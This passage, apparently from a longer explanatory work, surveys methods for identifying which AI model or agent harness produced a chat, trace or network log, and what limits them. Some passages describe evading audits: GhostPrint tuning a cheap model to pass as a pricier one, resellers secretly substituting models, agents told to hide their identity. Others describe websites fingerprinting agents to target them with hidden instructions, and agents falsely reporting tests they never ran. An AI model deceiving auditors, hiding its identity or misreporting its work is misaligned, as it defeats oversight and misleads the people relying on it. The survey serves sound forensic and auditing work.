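Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can't prove which weights ran, because it only compares a trace with the behaviour of known models, and developers can train one model to behave like another. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which showed that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate a fingerprint, but they did not test their own method against deliberate imitation. They describe their verdicts only as behavioural evidence about a service's claim about which model it runs.

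Collecting more traces wouldn't remove this limit if an imitation produced every behaviour exactly as often as A does. Any trace would then be equally probable from either model, so the likelihood ratio would stay at 1 however many traces investigators collected. Real imitations are likely to be imperfect, so investigators might be able to tell the two models apart with enough traces. To do that, they would need to know how the imitation behaves, and whoever built it has little reason to provide samples.

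A poor match doesn't rule out A either, because A may have run in a harness in which nobody had enrolled it. Even if a match with an open-weight model is correct, accusing a company that hosts the model requires separate evidence that the company served the calls.

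## Experiments that question the system

Investigators who can still reach a suspect system can choose what to ask it. Suppose that a week after the break-in, a chatbot posing as the hospital's billing office starts messaging patients. The chatbot answers anyone who writes to it, so investigators can ask it and a set of known models the same questions and compare the answers.

To identify the model behind a chatbot, investigators would first choose test questions and collect answers from known models under many different settings. They would then train a program to recognise each model from its answers, put the same questions to the chatbot, and run the chatbot's answers through the program. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because an operator's instructions can change a model's answers more than switching to a different model does.

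### Choosing questions that separate models

A good probe gets different answers from different models but the same answer from any one model, however a deployer has set it up, and few questions do both. In *TRAP* (2024), Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues repeatedly asked several models for a random string of four digits. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always answered "1234", so the question couldn't separate those three. Llama-2-13B-chat's answer seemed distinctive but changed with the system prompt. It always answered "4529" at first, and always "8273" under a marketing prompt.

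One method adds a string of characters, found by computer search, to a request for a random number. The string makes one particular model give a number chosen in advance, while other models still answer at random. The method recognised the target model from one question over 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The search requires the target's weights, so the method suits a developer who wants to know whether somebody else is running its model. For example, in January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unidentified model to Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee. The hospital's investigators don't have the weights of closed models, so they could use the method only on open-weight ones.

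Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap*, a tool that identifies which of many models is answering without needing their weights. They wrote about 50 candidate questions and searched for a small set that worked well together. The eight they kept include questions about the model's training data, a greeting in mixed languages, an ethical question and a request the model should refuse. Refusals are useful because their wording varies between models but changes little with the system prompt. Even a false answer about who made the model can help, as when Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi.

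The researchers simulated applications built on 42 model versions, varying the system prompt, the amount of randomness, and extra steps such as looking up documents before answering. A small neural network trained on the answers named the right version over 95% of the time. The researchers also built an open-set method, which turns the eight answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest list in a database. Investigators can add a new model to that database without retraining the network. This method was about 91% accurate on models used in its training.

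### Naming a chatbot's base model from ordinary conversation

Some of LLMmap's questions would look strange to a scammer watching the billing chatbot's messages, and the scammer might shut the chatbot down or change its instructions. White and colleagues therefore use only ordinary conversation. Their "detective" agent, run by a small Qwen model, chats with the target about something like a customer-service problem or a negotiation. A classifier then reads only the target's messages.

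The researchers distinguish naming the base model underneath a deployer's instructions from deciding whether two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt. They call only the second task fingerprinting.

The training data consisted of 240,000 conversations with six models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-4B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Each model ran under 40 system prompts that instructed it to be, for example, concise, formal or cheerful. The conversations covered 70 topics, and the target model responded about five times in each.

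A fairly simple classifier identified the right base model 98% of the time, using counts of words and short runs of characters, along with habits such as punctuation and message length. It even distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same model, with 95% accuracy.

The 98% applies to a closed set of six models, and the billing chatbot could be running any of dozens. White and colleagues also used cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the collection and testing on the rest. The test conversations came from the same pool of prompts and topics as the training ones, whereas a scammer's prompt would be new to the classifier. White and colleagues couldn't check the method on real chatbots because their operators don't disclose which model they use.

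The same kind of classifier can recognise system prompts, but less accurately. It told two prompts apart with 91% accuracy on average, but with less than 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. When it had to choose among many prompts, accuracy was around 63% at best. Each combination of model and prompt also needed about 1,000 labelled conversations, which investigators can't collect for a scammer's private instructions.

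### Linking two chatbots through their hidden instructions

Investigators can avoid that problem if they only want to know whether two chatbots share a prompt. If a second hospital reports a similar billing chatbot, for example, a shared prompt would suggest that the same operator or supplier was behind both.

White and colleagues trained a language model to read two conversations together and score how likely they were to have come from the same agent. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. In every non-matching test pair, both conversations came from the same base model and only the system prompt differed, so the trained model couldn't separate them by detecting a change of base model.

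The experiment measured success with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50.

An AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rate at any particular one. At one threshold the paper recommends for single conversations, the program found 37% of matching pairs and wrongly linked 9.5% of non-matching ones. With 50 conversations per agent, it found 76% and wrongly linked 7.3%. Another table gives better results, with 46% of matching pairs found from single conversations and 96% from 50, both at a false positive rate of 5%. The two sets of figures conflict if they describe the same data, so the error rates are uncertain. Either way, single conversations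 would be a poor basis for searching thousands of scams, because so few pairs share an operator that most links would be false.

The method still reached an AUC of 0.75 for single conversations on three base models that weren't used in training. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back up to 0.94. Shortening the conversations lowered the AUC more. In a smaller test on GPT-4.1 nano, it fell from 0.87 with three of the target's replies to 0.69 with only the first.

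White and colleagues also tried the method on deployed systems. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' assistants, then removed the airlines' names and scrambled details such as destinations and flight numbers. The program could still identify which conversations came from the same assistant, with an AUC of 0.87 for single excerpts and 0.93 when it combined 50. Some of this accuracy could come from differences in the airlines' policies, which the assistants would have had to explain.

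The test closest to the billing chatbot used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but scammers often repeat messages, which makes matching easy. With repeated messages removed, the AUC fell to 0.81 according to the results section, although the paper gives 0.87 elsewhere. The researchers knew which conversations came from the same account, but not whether an AI had written the messages or what its instructions were. The result therefore supports using the program to link conversations from the same account, but it doesn't directly show that the program detected a shared prompt.

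### What instructions, tools and language do to accuracy

Real chatbots often have long instructions, search for documents and use other software before they reply. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) retrained LLMmap on 14 models and tested it on 1,000 simulated applications with system prompts it hadn't seen. With ten queries, it named the right model 74% of the time, below the 95% its creators reported, even though it had only 14 models to choose from instead of 42.

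New instructions may not explain the whole drop. Bhardwaj and Mishra had to write their own system prompts because the LLMmap researchers hadn't published all of theirs. They also appear to have trained and validated the tool at different randomness settings.

They then added a second classifier, which reads replies to questions an application's users would normally ask, such as a request to a language tutor for tips on improving their English. Alone, it was 79% accurate with ten replies. A weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities was 86.5% accurate, so each picked up something the other missed. For the billing chatbot, investigators could mix a few special probes with ordinary questions about a bill.

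Tests on working agents suggest that a deployer's instructions can interfere with identification much more. In *From Lab to Wild*, Siposova (2026) ran the open-set version of LLMmap on a customer-service bot, an email assistant and a research assistant. She works for Lasso Security, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Each application ran on 13 older models, giving only 39 trials for each setup.

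| Setup | Exact model named | Exact model, or at least its family or vendor | Exact model among the five closest matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no instructions | 62% | 87% | 87% |
| Ordinary agent with tools | 51% | 87% | 77% |
| Agent told to reply in German | 38% | 59% | 62% |
| Agent with restrictive instructions | 18% | 49% | 36% |

The restrictive instructions told the agent to refuse to identify itself, follow a rigid format and use a tool on every turn. Only the drop under these instructions is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the model alone and the ordinary agent is four trials out of 39, which could easily be due to chance. The German result is suggestive but isn't significant after the correction.

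Siposova didn't test tools separately from the rest of the agent, so her results can't show how much damage tools alone do. Bhardwaj and Mishra's study partly supports the finding that instructions matter, although Mishra also works for an AI security company, Repello AI. Their study didn't test tools or other languages, so the evidence on those comes from one vendor's small experiment.

LLMmap's wrong answers also became harder to spot. For the models alone and for ordinary agents, correct matches tended to be closer to the enrolled examples than wrong ones, so investigators could have discarded the distant matches. That difference disappeared under the German and restrictive instructions. LLMmap identified the right model in seven of the 39 restrictive trials, but investigators could not have told which seven were correct.

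### Is the provider running the model it advertises?

If the billing chatbot's operator is a customer of a hosting company, the company's records may list a model. That record is useful only if the company actually ran that model. Checking this is easier than identifying an unknown chatbot, because the auditor starts with one named model and can usually get genuine answers from it to compare with the chatbot's.

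*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes what a provider might be running, deliberately or by accident, in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a model from another family, or a version that somebody has trained further. Formally, a substitution has occurred if the provider's answers follow a different probability distribution from the advertised model's for at least some prompts.

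Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this definition into a statistical test. The auditor puts the same prompts to the genuine model and to the service, several times each because models vary their answers. A common form of the test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which their characters agree, and then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

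> MMD<sup>2</sup> = average similarity among the genuine answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers within each set have an average similarity of 0.6, but answers from different sets only 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To see whether a result that large could be chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and redo the calculation, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce a result at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the genuine model.

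The test doesn't identify the replacement model. It also can't show that a provider was dishonest, because some legitimate changes alter a model's answers too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit raised an alarm after different changes. A complete change of base model raised an alarm 78% of the time, and switching the same model between minimal and high reasoning effort raised one 61% of the time. A slight change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, raised one 8% of the time.

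An alarm is therefore nearly ten times as likely after a change of model as after a slight change in temperature, but only about 1.3 times as likely as after a change in reasoning effort. If the provider might have changed the reasoning effort, an alarm is very weak evidence of substitution. An auditor should ask about reasoning effort, or fix it in the request where the service allows this, before accusing the provider of substituting the model.

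Resellers can also mix models, sending some requests to the advertised one and the rest to a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates audits on complete and partial substitution with 16 models from ten families, and scores them partly on how well they estimate the share of requests diverted. That share can be difficult to estimate. In the tests where every request was diverted, the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* put the share at only 53% on average.

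Auditors have found discrepancies in commercial services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap and model equality testing to compare three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, with the official services on sets of maths, science and safety questions. On the maths and science questions, answers from one service's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models, and the LLMmap results agreed. This agreement matters because an auditor who ran 32 tests on honest services at the 5% threshold would expect one or two false alarms.

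*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a passed test covers only the answers that the auditor collected. A service could change models after passing. *KBF* (2026), which audits services by asking factual questions to find the limits of a model's knowledge, treats a failed test only as evidence that the service is inconsistent with the reference under the tested conditions. For the hospital, a failed test would mean that investigators couldn't rely on the model name in that company's records.

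### Tracing a modified copy to its base model

An auditor checking a provider wants to detect even small changes to the model, while someone tracing a fault in Kimi K2.5 wants a test that still recognises Kimi after a company such as Cursor has trained it further. For tracing, a fingerprint has to survive extra training and be specific enough that unrelated models don't share it.

LeaFBench is a collection of models for testing whether identification methods still work on modified models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which uses it, describes 149 versions built from seven base models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. Some are fine-tuned (trained further), merged from several models or distilled. Others are the same model with a different system prompt or access to documents. The study's own method estimates how a model's answers shift when the question changes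 slightly, and it needs 200 queries per model.

Tracing can work well for copies that keep most of the original's parameters. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* reports that its method recognised more than 92% of true copies, with a false positive rate close to zero, even when the suspect models screened for suspicious questions. That figure covers only the questions that passed the screening. The method needs about 300 questions, compared with LLMmap's eight, and an operator might notice them.

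Some methods of this kind also require the original model's weights. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi are public, so anyone could use such a method to look for copies of it. Only Anthropic could do the same for Claude, because Claude's weights are not public.

Distilled models are harder to identify because "base model" can mean either the model that was trained or the model whose answers it was trained on. If a developer trains Qwen on Claude's answers, a test might reasonably match either one. Investigators looking for a fault in the original parameters would need to find Qwen, while those tracing the source of a dangerous skill might need to find Claude, so a classifier that gives only one name wouldn't be enough for both purposes.

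The models in LeaFBench are also small, with 1.1 billion to 14 billion parameters. High accuracy on them wouldn't guarantee the same result for the much larger models behind many current agents, or for a copy that has had as much extra training as Composer 2.

### A weaker model that passes the test

All of these methods are less reliable if a provider tries to deceive the auditor. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tested this with GhostPrint, their technique for tuning a cheap model to pass as a more expensive one. They used three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The table shows how often two auditing methods accepted the smaller model as the larger one.

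| Smaller model posing as the larger | LLMmap, before tuning | LLMmap, after tuning | Model equality testing, before tuning | Model equality testing, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 2B as 7B | 12% | 95% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 76% | 33% | 40% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6% | 80% | 43% | 60% |

LLMmap accepted the real 7B model in 92% of tests and the tuned 2B Gemma model slightly more often. Model equality testing was harder to fool, but it accepted even the untouched Qwen and Phi models in a third or more of its tests. In this experiment, it therefore often missed a switch that the provider had made no effort to hide.

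Zhang and colleagues found it much harder to imitate a model from another family when LLMmap was the auditor. The imitation succeeded in 0% of tests for one of the two pairs they tried and 6% for the other. But the same kind of imitation succeeded over 95% of the time against a simpler classifier trained to distinguish only two models. So an investigator can't assume that a match identifies even the right family.

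The imitations copied the larger models' style without gaining their ability. On a test of school maths problems, the tuned Gemma model scored 9%, and the model it imitated scored 50%. An auditor could therefore add difficult problems to the probes, although this would help less with Phi-3, where the corresponding scores were 78% and 86%.

Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the provider knew the auditing method and the kind of questions to expect. That is realistic for a published tool such as LLMmap, whose eight questions are public. They analysed a single layer of a model mathematically and found that a small adjustment can't reproduce a larger model's behaviour on every input but can come close on a narrow set of questions. Auditors would do better to vary their questions widely and keep some private.

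The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the technique would work on today's leading models. No direct reply to the study seems to have appeared. Until somebody tests a defence, a match from a published set of probes is much weaker evidence against a provider that had a reason to cheat than against one that didn't.

### When there is nothing left to question

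Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that this kind of probing requires direct and repeated access to the system. Gubri and colleagues also assume such access. It is available for a commercial service, and for the billing chatbot as long as its operator keeps it running.

If the operator shuts the chatbot down, the patients' saved messages may still be useful. The classifiers that White and colleagues trained need only a transcript, so investigators could compare the saved conversations with each other or with those from another hospital. The results would probably be worse than in the main experiments, where the detective agent kept the conversation on a chosen topic. A patient might also have replied once and then stopped, leaving little text.

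The file-server intruder left no conversation. The investigators can still test the candidate models by giving each one a similar task on a copy of the server and recording the commands it issues, but they can compare those commands only with what the server logged on the night of the intrusion.

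## Experiments that watch the agent's actions

Several research teams have tested whether a record of actions like the hospital's server log is enough to identify an agent. Their experiments cover web browsing, programming tasks and encrypted network traffic. The reported success rates range from about 75% to 100%, but they aren't directly comparable because some experiments identify the model and others identify the product or harness around it.

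### Fourteen models on Wikipedia and Amazon

The browsing experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues is good evidence that actions can identify a model, because every agent in the main tests used the same harness. In two of the four task sets, the agents answered questions using Wikipedia, and in the other two they had to find products on Amazon. Three sets had 300 tasks each and the fourth had 150. Each of the 14 models attempted every task once, with a five-minute limit. The researchers trained their classifier on half of the tasks in each set, chose its settings using a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter.

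The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For model A, precision is the share of traces labelled "A" that came from A, and recall is the share of A's traces that the classifier labelled "A".

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 60% precision and 90% recall for A has an F1 of 72%. The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the models.

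The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. Macro F1 across all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, while guessing would give about 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. Identifying only the model's family raised the average by at most about three points, which suggests that few of the mistakes came from confusing closely related models.

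Precision would be much lower for a model that rarely visited a real website, but in these tests every model attempted the same tasks.

On one of the Wikipedia sets, Lugoloobi and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many questions a model answered correctly and how easy it was to identify. This suggests that the classifier was not just separating models that browse well from those that browse badly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was harder to identify than most, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and was among the easiest.

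### From clicks to a name

The following trace is invented and simplified, but it contains the kinds of events the researchers recorded. In it, an agent is looking for a fact about Oslo.

| Seconds since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Click on the search box |
| 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 | Four keypresses, spelling "Oslo" |
| 9.4 | Enter key |
| 10.0 | A new page loads |
| 15.0 | Scroll down |
| 19.0 | Click on a link |
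| 19.4 | A new page loads |
| 25.0 | Scroll down |

The next step is to turn these 11 events into features, which are numbers that a classifier can compare. Lugoloobi and colleagues calculate 41 features. In this trace, the first event comes after 5 seconds. The ten gaps between events average 2 seconds, but their median is 0.5 seconds, because the agent types quickly and pauses for much longer between steps. One of the two clicks is on a link, and one of the five keypresses is a control key instead of a letter.

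The classifier, a standard program called XGBoost, passes these numbers through hundreds of small decision trees. One tree might check whether the gaps vary by more than 3 seconds and whether more than half of the clicks are on links, then raise some models' scores and lower others'. The classifier picks the model with the highest total score.

A verdict on this trace would be unreliable because 11 events are too few. When the researchers showed their classifier only the first 10 events of each test trace, its macro F1 was 27%. It rose to 56% with 50 events and 72% with 100, close to the 75% for complete traces. Even a long log from the hospital's file server wouldn't include clicks or scrolling, so investigators would have to define features for commands and collect new samples from every candidate model.

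### Why pauses carry so much of the signal

The longest gaps in the Oslo trace, from 4 to 5.6 seconds, are mostly time the harness spent waiting while the model received a picture of the page and wrote its next step. These pauses differ between models because some write a long plan first and others act almost at once. The 0.1-second gaps between letters come from the typing software, so they reveal more about the harness than about the model.

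The browsing classifier relied most on how much the gaps between clicks varied, their average length and the time before the first action. But these times also include network delay, any queue at the provider and the time the provider's processors take. If a provider moved a model to faster machines, the model's pauses would get shorter even though its decisions stayed the same.

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran nine of the 14 models on their own machines and accessed the other five through outside services. They accessed Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify, through the reseller OpenRouter, which might have caused some of its distinctive timing.

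To test part of this problem, the researchers ran three open-weight models with two serving programs. A classifier trained on traces from one program still had a macro F1 of 83% to 84% on traces from the other, compared with about 33% for guessing. When they removed the timing features, it scored 70% to 73%. Actions alone therefore helped identify the model, at least among three candidates. The test didn't compare different processors or server locations.

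Deployers can also disturb the timing by adding random delays between actions. When the researchers did this, a classifier trained on ordinary traces became much less accurate. Retraining it on delayed traces largely restored its accuracy, partly because it relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. Instructions to browse in a fixed way had a similar effect in a test with four models. Macro F1 fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining.

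Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that neither measure reliably protects against identification. This is fair for a website that can keep collecting traces and retraining. An investigator with a single trace from a finished break-in is worse off, because retraining would require knowing what the deployer had changed.

### The same model in another harness

The classifier is also sensitive to the task, the website and, above all, the harness. The first four rows of the table come from tests with all 14 models, where random guessing gives about 7% accuracy. The last three come from tests with six models, where it gives about 17%.

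| Training traces | Test traces | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tasks | The same set | 73–79% |
| One set of tasks | The other set on the same website | 41–56% |
| Both sets on one website | Either of those sets | 71–81% |
| One website | The other website | 26–30% |
| One harness | The same harness | 80–83% |
| One harness | The other harness | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 74–81% |

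The main tests used a harness called Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots of the page. The second harness, Browser Use, also gives it the page's text and structure. Habits that identify a model in one harness may therefore disappear in the other. For example, a model that can read a whole page at once may not need to scroll. The harness also determines which actions the model can take and how they are carried out.

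Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, so the model still left a recognisable pattern in each one. Investigators could use this approach if the intruder had chosen a popular harness. They would have to enrol each candidate model in each candidate harness, which means 140 combinations for 14 models and ten harnesses. They couldn't do this for a private harness unless they obtained a copy.

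### Recognising the agent system instead of the model

The harness may be easier to recognise. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website and a recording system called MARK to distinguish six agent systems: the open-source AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They sent each system through the same seven pages 30 times, although four of the six skipped the last page every time. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel, and the last page showed its response after a delay. They also recorded human visitors and three conventional web crawlers.

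MARK combines the timing of requests and the visitor's behaviour on the page with information from TLS and HTTP headers. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. A visitor's opening TLS message lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference, and different software sends different lists. HTTP headers are labels sent with each request that describe the browser and the purpose of the request.

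Browser Use was easy to recognise because 89% of its requests had combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't send. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost alike at the network level but behaved differently on the page. AutoGen and Skyvern could fill in a form with almost no keypresses because their software inserts the text directly, while the three companies' agents pressed 40 to 70 keys per session.

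A simple decision tree that used all of these signals distinguished the six agent systems, the human visitors and the crawlers with 100% accuracy. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between models can't explain how MARK told them apart. Kang and colleagues kept the model the same to "fingerprint agents, not models". The other three systems each came with their own model, so the experiment can't separate the model's influence from the software's. It also doesn't show whether MARK would detect a switch from GPT to Claude in Browser Use.

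The perfect score comes from 180 agent visits to one website under one set of instructions. Even if the researchers had tested the classifier on all 180, a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would have had a 16% chance of making no mistakes. Some of the signals may also depend on the computer instead of the agent. The order of encryption methods divided the six systems into two groups, and Kang and colleagues think this probably reflects the processors in their host machines. If so, the same system might fall into the other group on a different machine.

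A website could still use MARK to recognise the harness from its network traffic, then apply a model classifier trained on traces from that harness. Neither study tested this combination, and it would only work for harnesses already enrolled.

### Habits in programming work

Programming tasks leave longer and more varied records than visits to a few web pages. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) analysed published traces of agents fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Its tool, ProcGrep, translates each trace into basic actions such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test. It then combines actions that often occur together into longer units, much as a compression program replaces repeated text. The result describes how an agent works without using the wording of its messages.

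A classifier using these descriptions identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when the test problems were absent from the training data, so it wasn't simply recognising particular problems. Some of the habits are easy to see. In the Claude 4 traces, for example, 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another.

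The collection included ten combinations of model and harness. Seven used the harness SWE-agent, while DARS, Agentless and Moatless each ran only one model. Only DeepSeek-V3 used Moatless, so a classifier could identify that model just by recognising the harness. The overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how well the method separates models in the same harness. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both ran in SWE-agent, and the classifier often confused them, with F1 scores of only 20% to 30%.

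Oderinwale also compared agents' habits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents choose actions in the same proportions and 1 when they have no actions in common. The divergence was 0.53 between the same model's traces in two harnesses and 0.52 between different generations of one model family. So changing the harness altered behaviour about as much as switching to an older or newer model from the same family, which fits the results from web browsing.

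The smallest difference, 0.25, was between Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on Claude 3.7's traces. An investigator who relied on working habits could therefore mistake a Qwen-based model for Claude. This is only one pair, and both models used the same harness, which would have made them more alike.

### Choosing the programming tasks

Oderinwale used existing traces. In LIDAR, which Wang and colleagues built to check advertised models, the auditor chooses the tasks and runs the harness. LIDAR is therefore an active method, but it uses mainly the agent's actions, whereas most active methods use the wording of answers.

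The auditor gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

- **Checking:** the agent repairs a function that handles blank text wrongly. One version leaves it free to decide whether to test the repair, and the other requires a test.
- **Recovering:** the agent runs some tests and then repairs a fault. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- **Resolving a conflict:** the agent changes how a program stores usernames. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the instructions.

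Three models did the first job differently. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after changing it. MiniMax M3 also looked at related code and ran the tests.

LIDAR describes the six runs with 272 numbers, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit and whether it reported a successful test that it had never run. It leaves out response times, so faster hardware shouldn't affect the result directly. The method then calculates how far these numbers are from reference samples of each enrolled model:

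> d<sup>2</sup> = (x − m)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − m)

Here x is the list of numbers from the service under test, m is a reference point for an enrolled model, and Σ describes how much the features vary between runs of the same model and which features tend to change together. With a single feature, the formula divides the squared difference by the feature's usual variance, so a difference counts for more when the feature is usually steady. If the service runs three more tests than the reference, the squared distance is 9 when the same model's count typically varies by one, but only 1 when it typically varies by three.

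Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. It identified the right model in 91.4% of tests with the harness OpenCode, 98.9% with OpenHands and 96.3% with mini-swe-agent. The best of three rival methods, which analyze the text of answers, scored between 67% and 81%. The researchers fixed LIDAR's features and settings before they tried mini-swe-agent, so that result suggests the design can work with a new harness. They still had to enrol each model again for that harness, using 90 runs per model.

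In a smaller test with six models, hidden instructions to conceal the model's identity had little effect. Accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97% to 92% in mini-swe-agent.

LIDAR can't help with the hospital's original log. But if investigators later found a programming service they suspected of supplying the model, they could run the harness themselves and see every action.

### When the right model is missing

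All the accuracies so far come from tests in which the right model or agent was one of the candidates. Lugoloobi and colleagues also removed each model from the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier could separate that model's traces from those of the other 13. They used AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify once enrolled, had three below-chance scores of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46. Its traces may have resembled another model's on the features the classifier had learned to use. The classifier could learn the differences that mattered when it was trained on labelled examples of Seed, but training without those examples didn't require it to.

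LIDAR has a separate detector for unknown models. Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 models, used four others to train the detector to recognise unknown models, and kept four more for the final test. LIDAR's balanced accuracy was about 80% in all three harnesses. This is the average of how often it accepts and correctly names an enrolled model and how often it rejects an unknown one.

LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to eight questions, did much worse in the same test. It attributed at least 90% of the samples from unknown models to enrolled ones. But the comparison favours LIDAR, because LLMmap's detector had no examples of unknown models to learn from.

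The four final unknowns also came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, all of which had enrolled models. That makes the test realistic for a new release from a familiar developer, but it doesn't show how LIDAR would handle a model from a developer with no enrolled models.

### Watching encrypted traffic

A network operator can't read encrypted messages but can still see their size and timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough to recognise which of 50 agents somebody is using. Its method, AgentPrint, divides the traffic between the user and the agent into short time slices and records the number of packets and the amount of data in each. A neural network then looks for patterns. For example, an agent that makes pictures may send a short description, pause and then transfer a large file.

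AgentPrint reached an F1 of 87% when the right agent was among the 50. When the tests included agents it wasn't trained on, the median score stayed above 80%. AgentPrint used requests chosen to make each agent use its special functions, because an email assistant answering a general question produces much less distinctive traffic.

These scores are for identifying applications, such as a diagram maker or a literature-search assistant, not the models they use. Two applications that use the same model can produce very different traffic. For the hospital, a simpler and perhaps more useful clue would be the addresses that the intruder's machine connected to. If the company that rented out the machine had kept records of them, they could show which provider or reseller the harness had contacted, without any classifier.

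Traffic analysis can also reveal personal information about the people who use agents. In a study of 49 volunteers, Zhang and colleagues guessed each person's occupation from the mix of agents they used. The correct category, out of 12 broad ones, was among the top three guesses 69% of the time, compared with 25% for three random guesses. A network operator that collected such data to catch harmful agents could also learn about its ordinary customers.

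### Several models in an unknown harness

None of these five experiments resembles a long intrusion by several cooperating models. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, lasted about four days and involved a combination of models. Lugoloobi and colleagues stopped each browsing session after five minutes, and in the MARK tests the longer visits by OpenAI's agent took about 12 minutes. The agents in Oderinwale's main comparison averaged 13 to 65 steps per problem, depending on the agent, and LIDAR's tasks are deliberately small.

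If an agent uses several models, investigators could confidently identify the wrong one. Suppose the hospital's intruder used model A for half of its commands and model B for the other half. If A usually pauses for 2 seconds and B for 10, the average pause is 6 seconds, which might match model C even though the intruder never used it. Greater variation in the pauses could reveal the mixture, but only if the investigators' method allowed for more than one model. Wang and colleagues leave agents that use several models, and unknown harnesses, to future work.

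Investigators could try to split the log wherever one model handed over to another, but they would first have to find those points, and each part would contain fewer events. In the browsing tests, the classifier needed about 100 events to approach its full accuracy. If agents handed over every 20 commands, the classifier would have much less data to work with, unless investigators could work out which parts came from the same model.

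Not knowing the harness makes this even harder. A classifier trained on the wrong harness might do no better than guessing, and the hospital would have no labelled samples to test it on. Its investigators could give several models a similar job in a few common harnesses and look for habits that persist across all of them. If they found none, they should report the model as unknown.

### The risk of helping attackers

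Identifying models can also help people attack AI agents, and Lugoloobi and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning about this. A website that recognises a visiting model could choose hidden instructions known to work on it, or show it pages designed to waste its owner's computing budget. It could also give false information only to that model, so an auditor who checked the site with another model would see nothing wrong.

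At their present accuracy, methods that recognise visiting agents may be more useful to attackers than to investigators. Suppose an attacker has a different trick for each of the 14 models and one chance per visit. With a classifier that was right three times in four, the attacker would usually choose the right trick, and a wrong choice would often mean only a failed attempt. An investigator who accused a provider on the same evidence could do serious damage.

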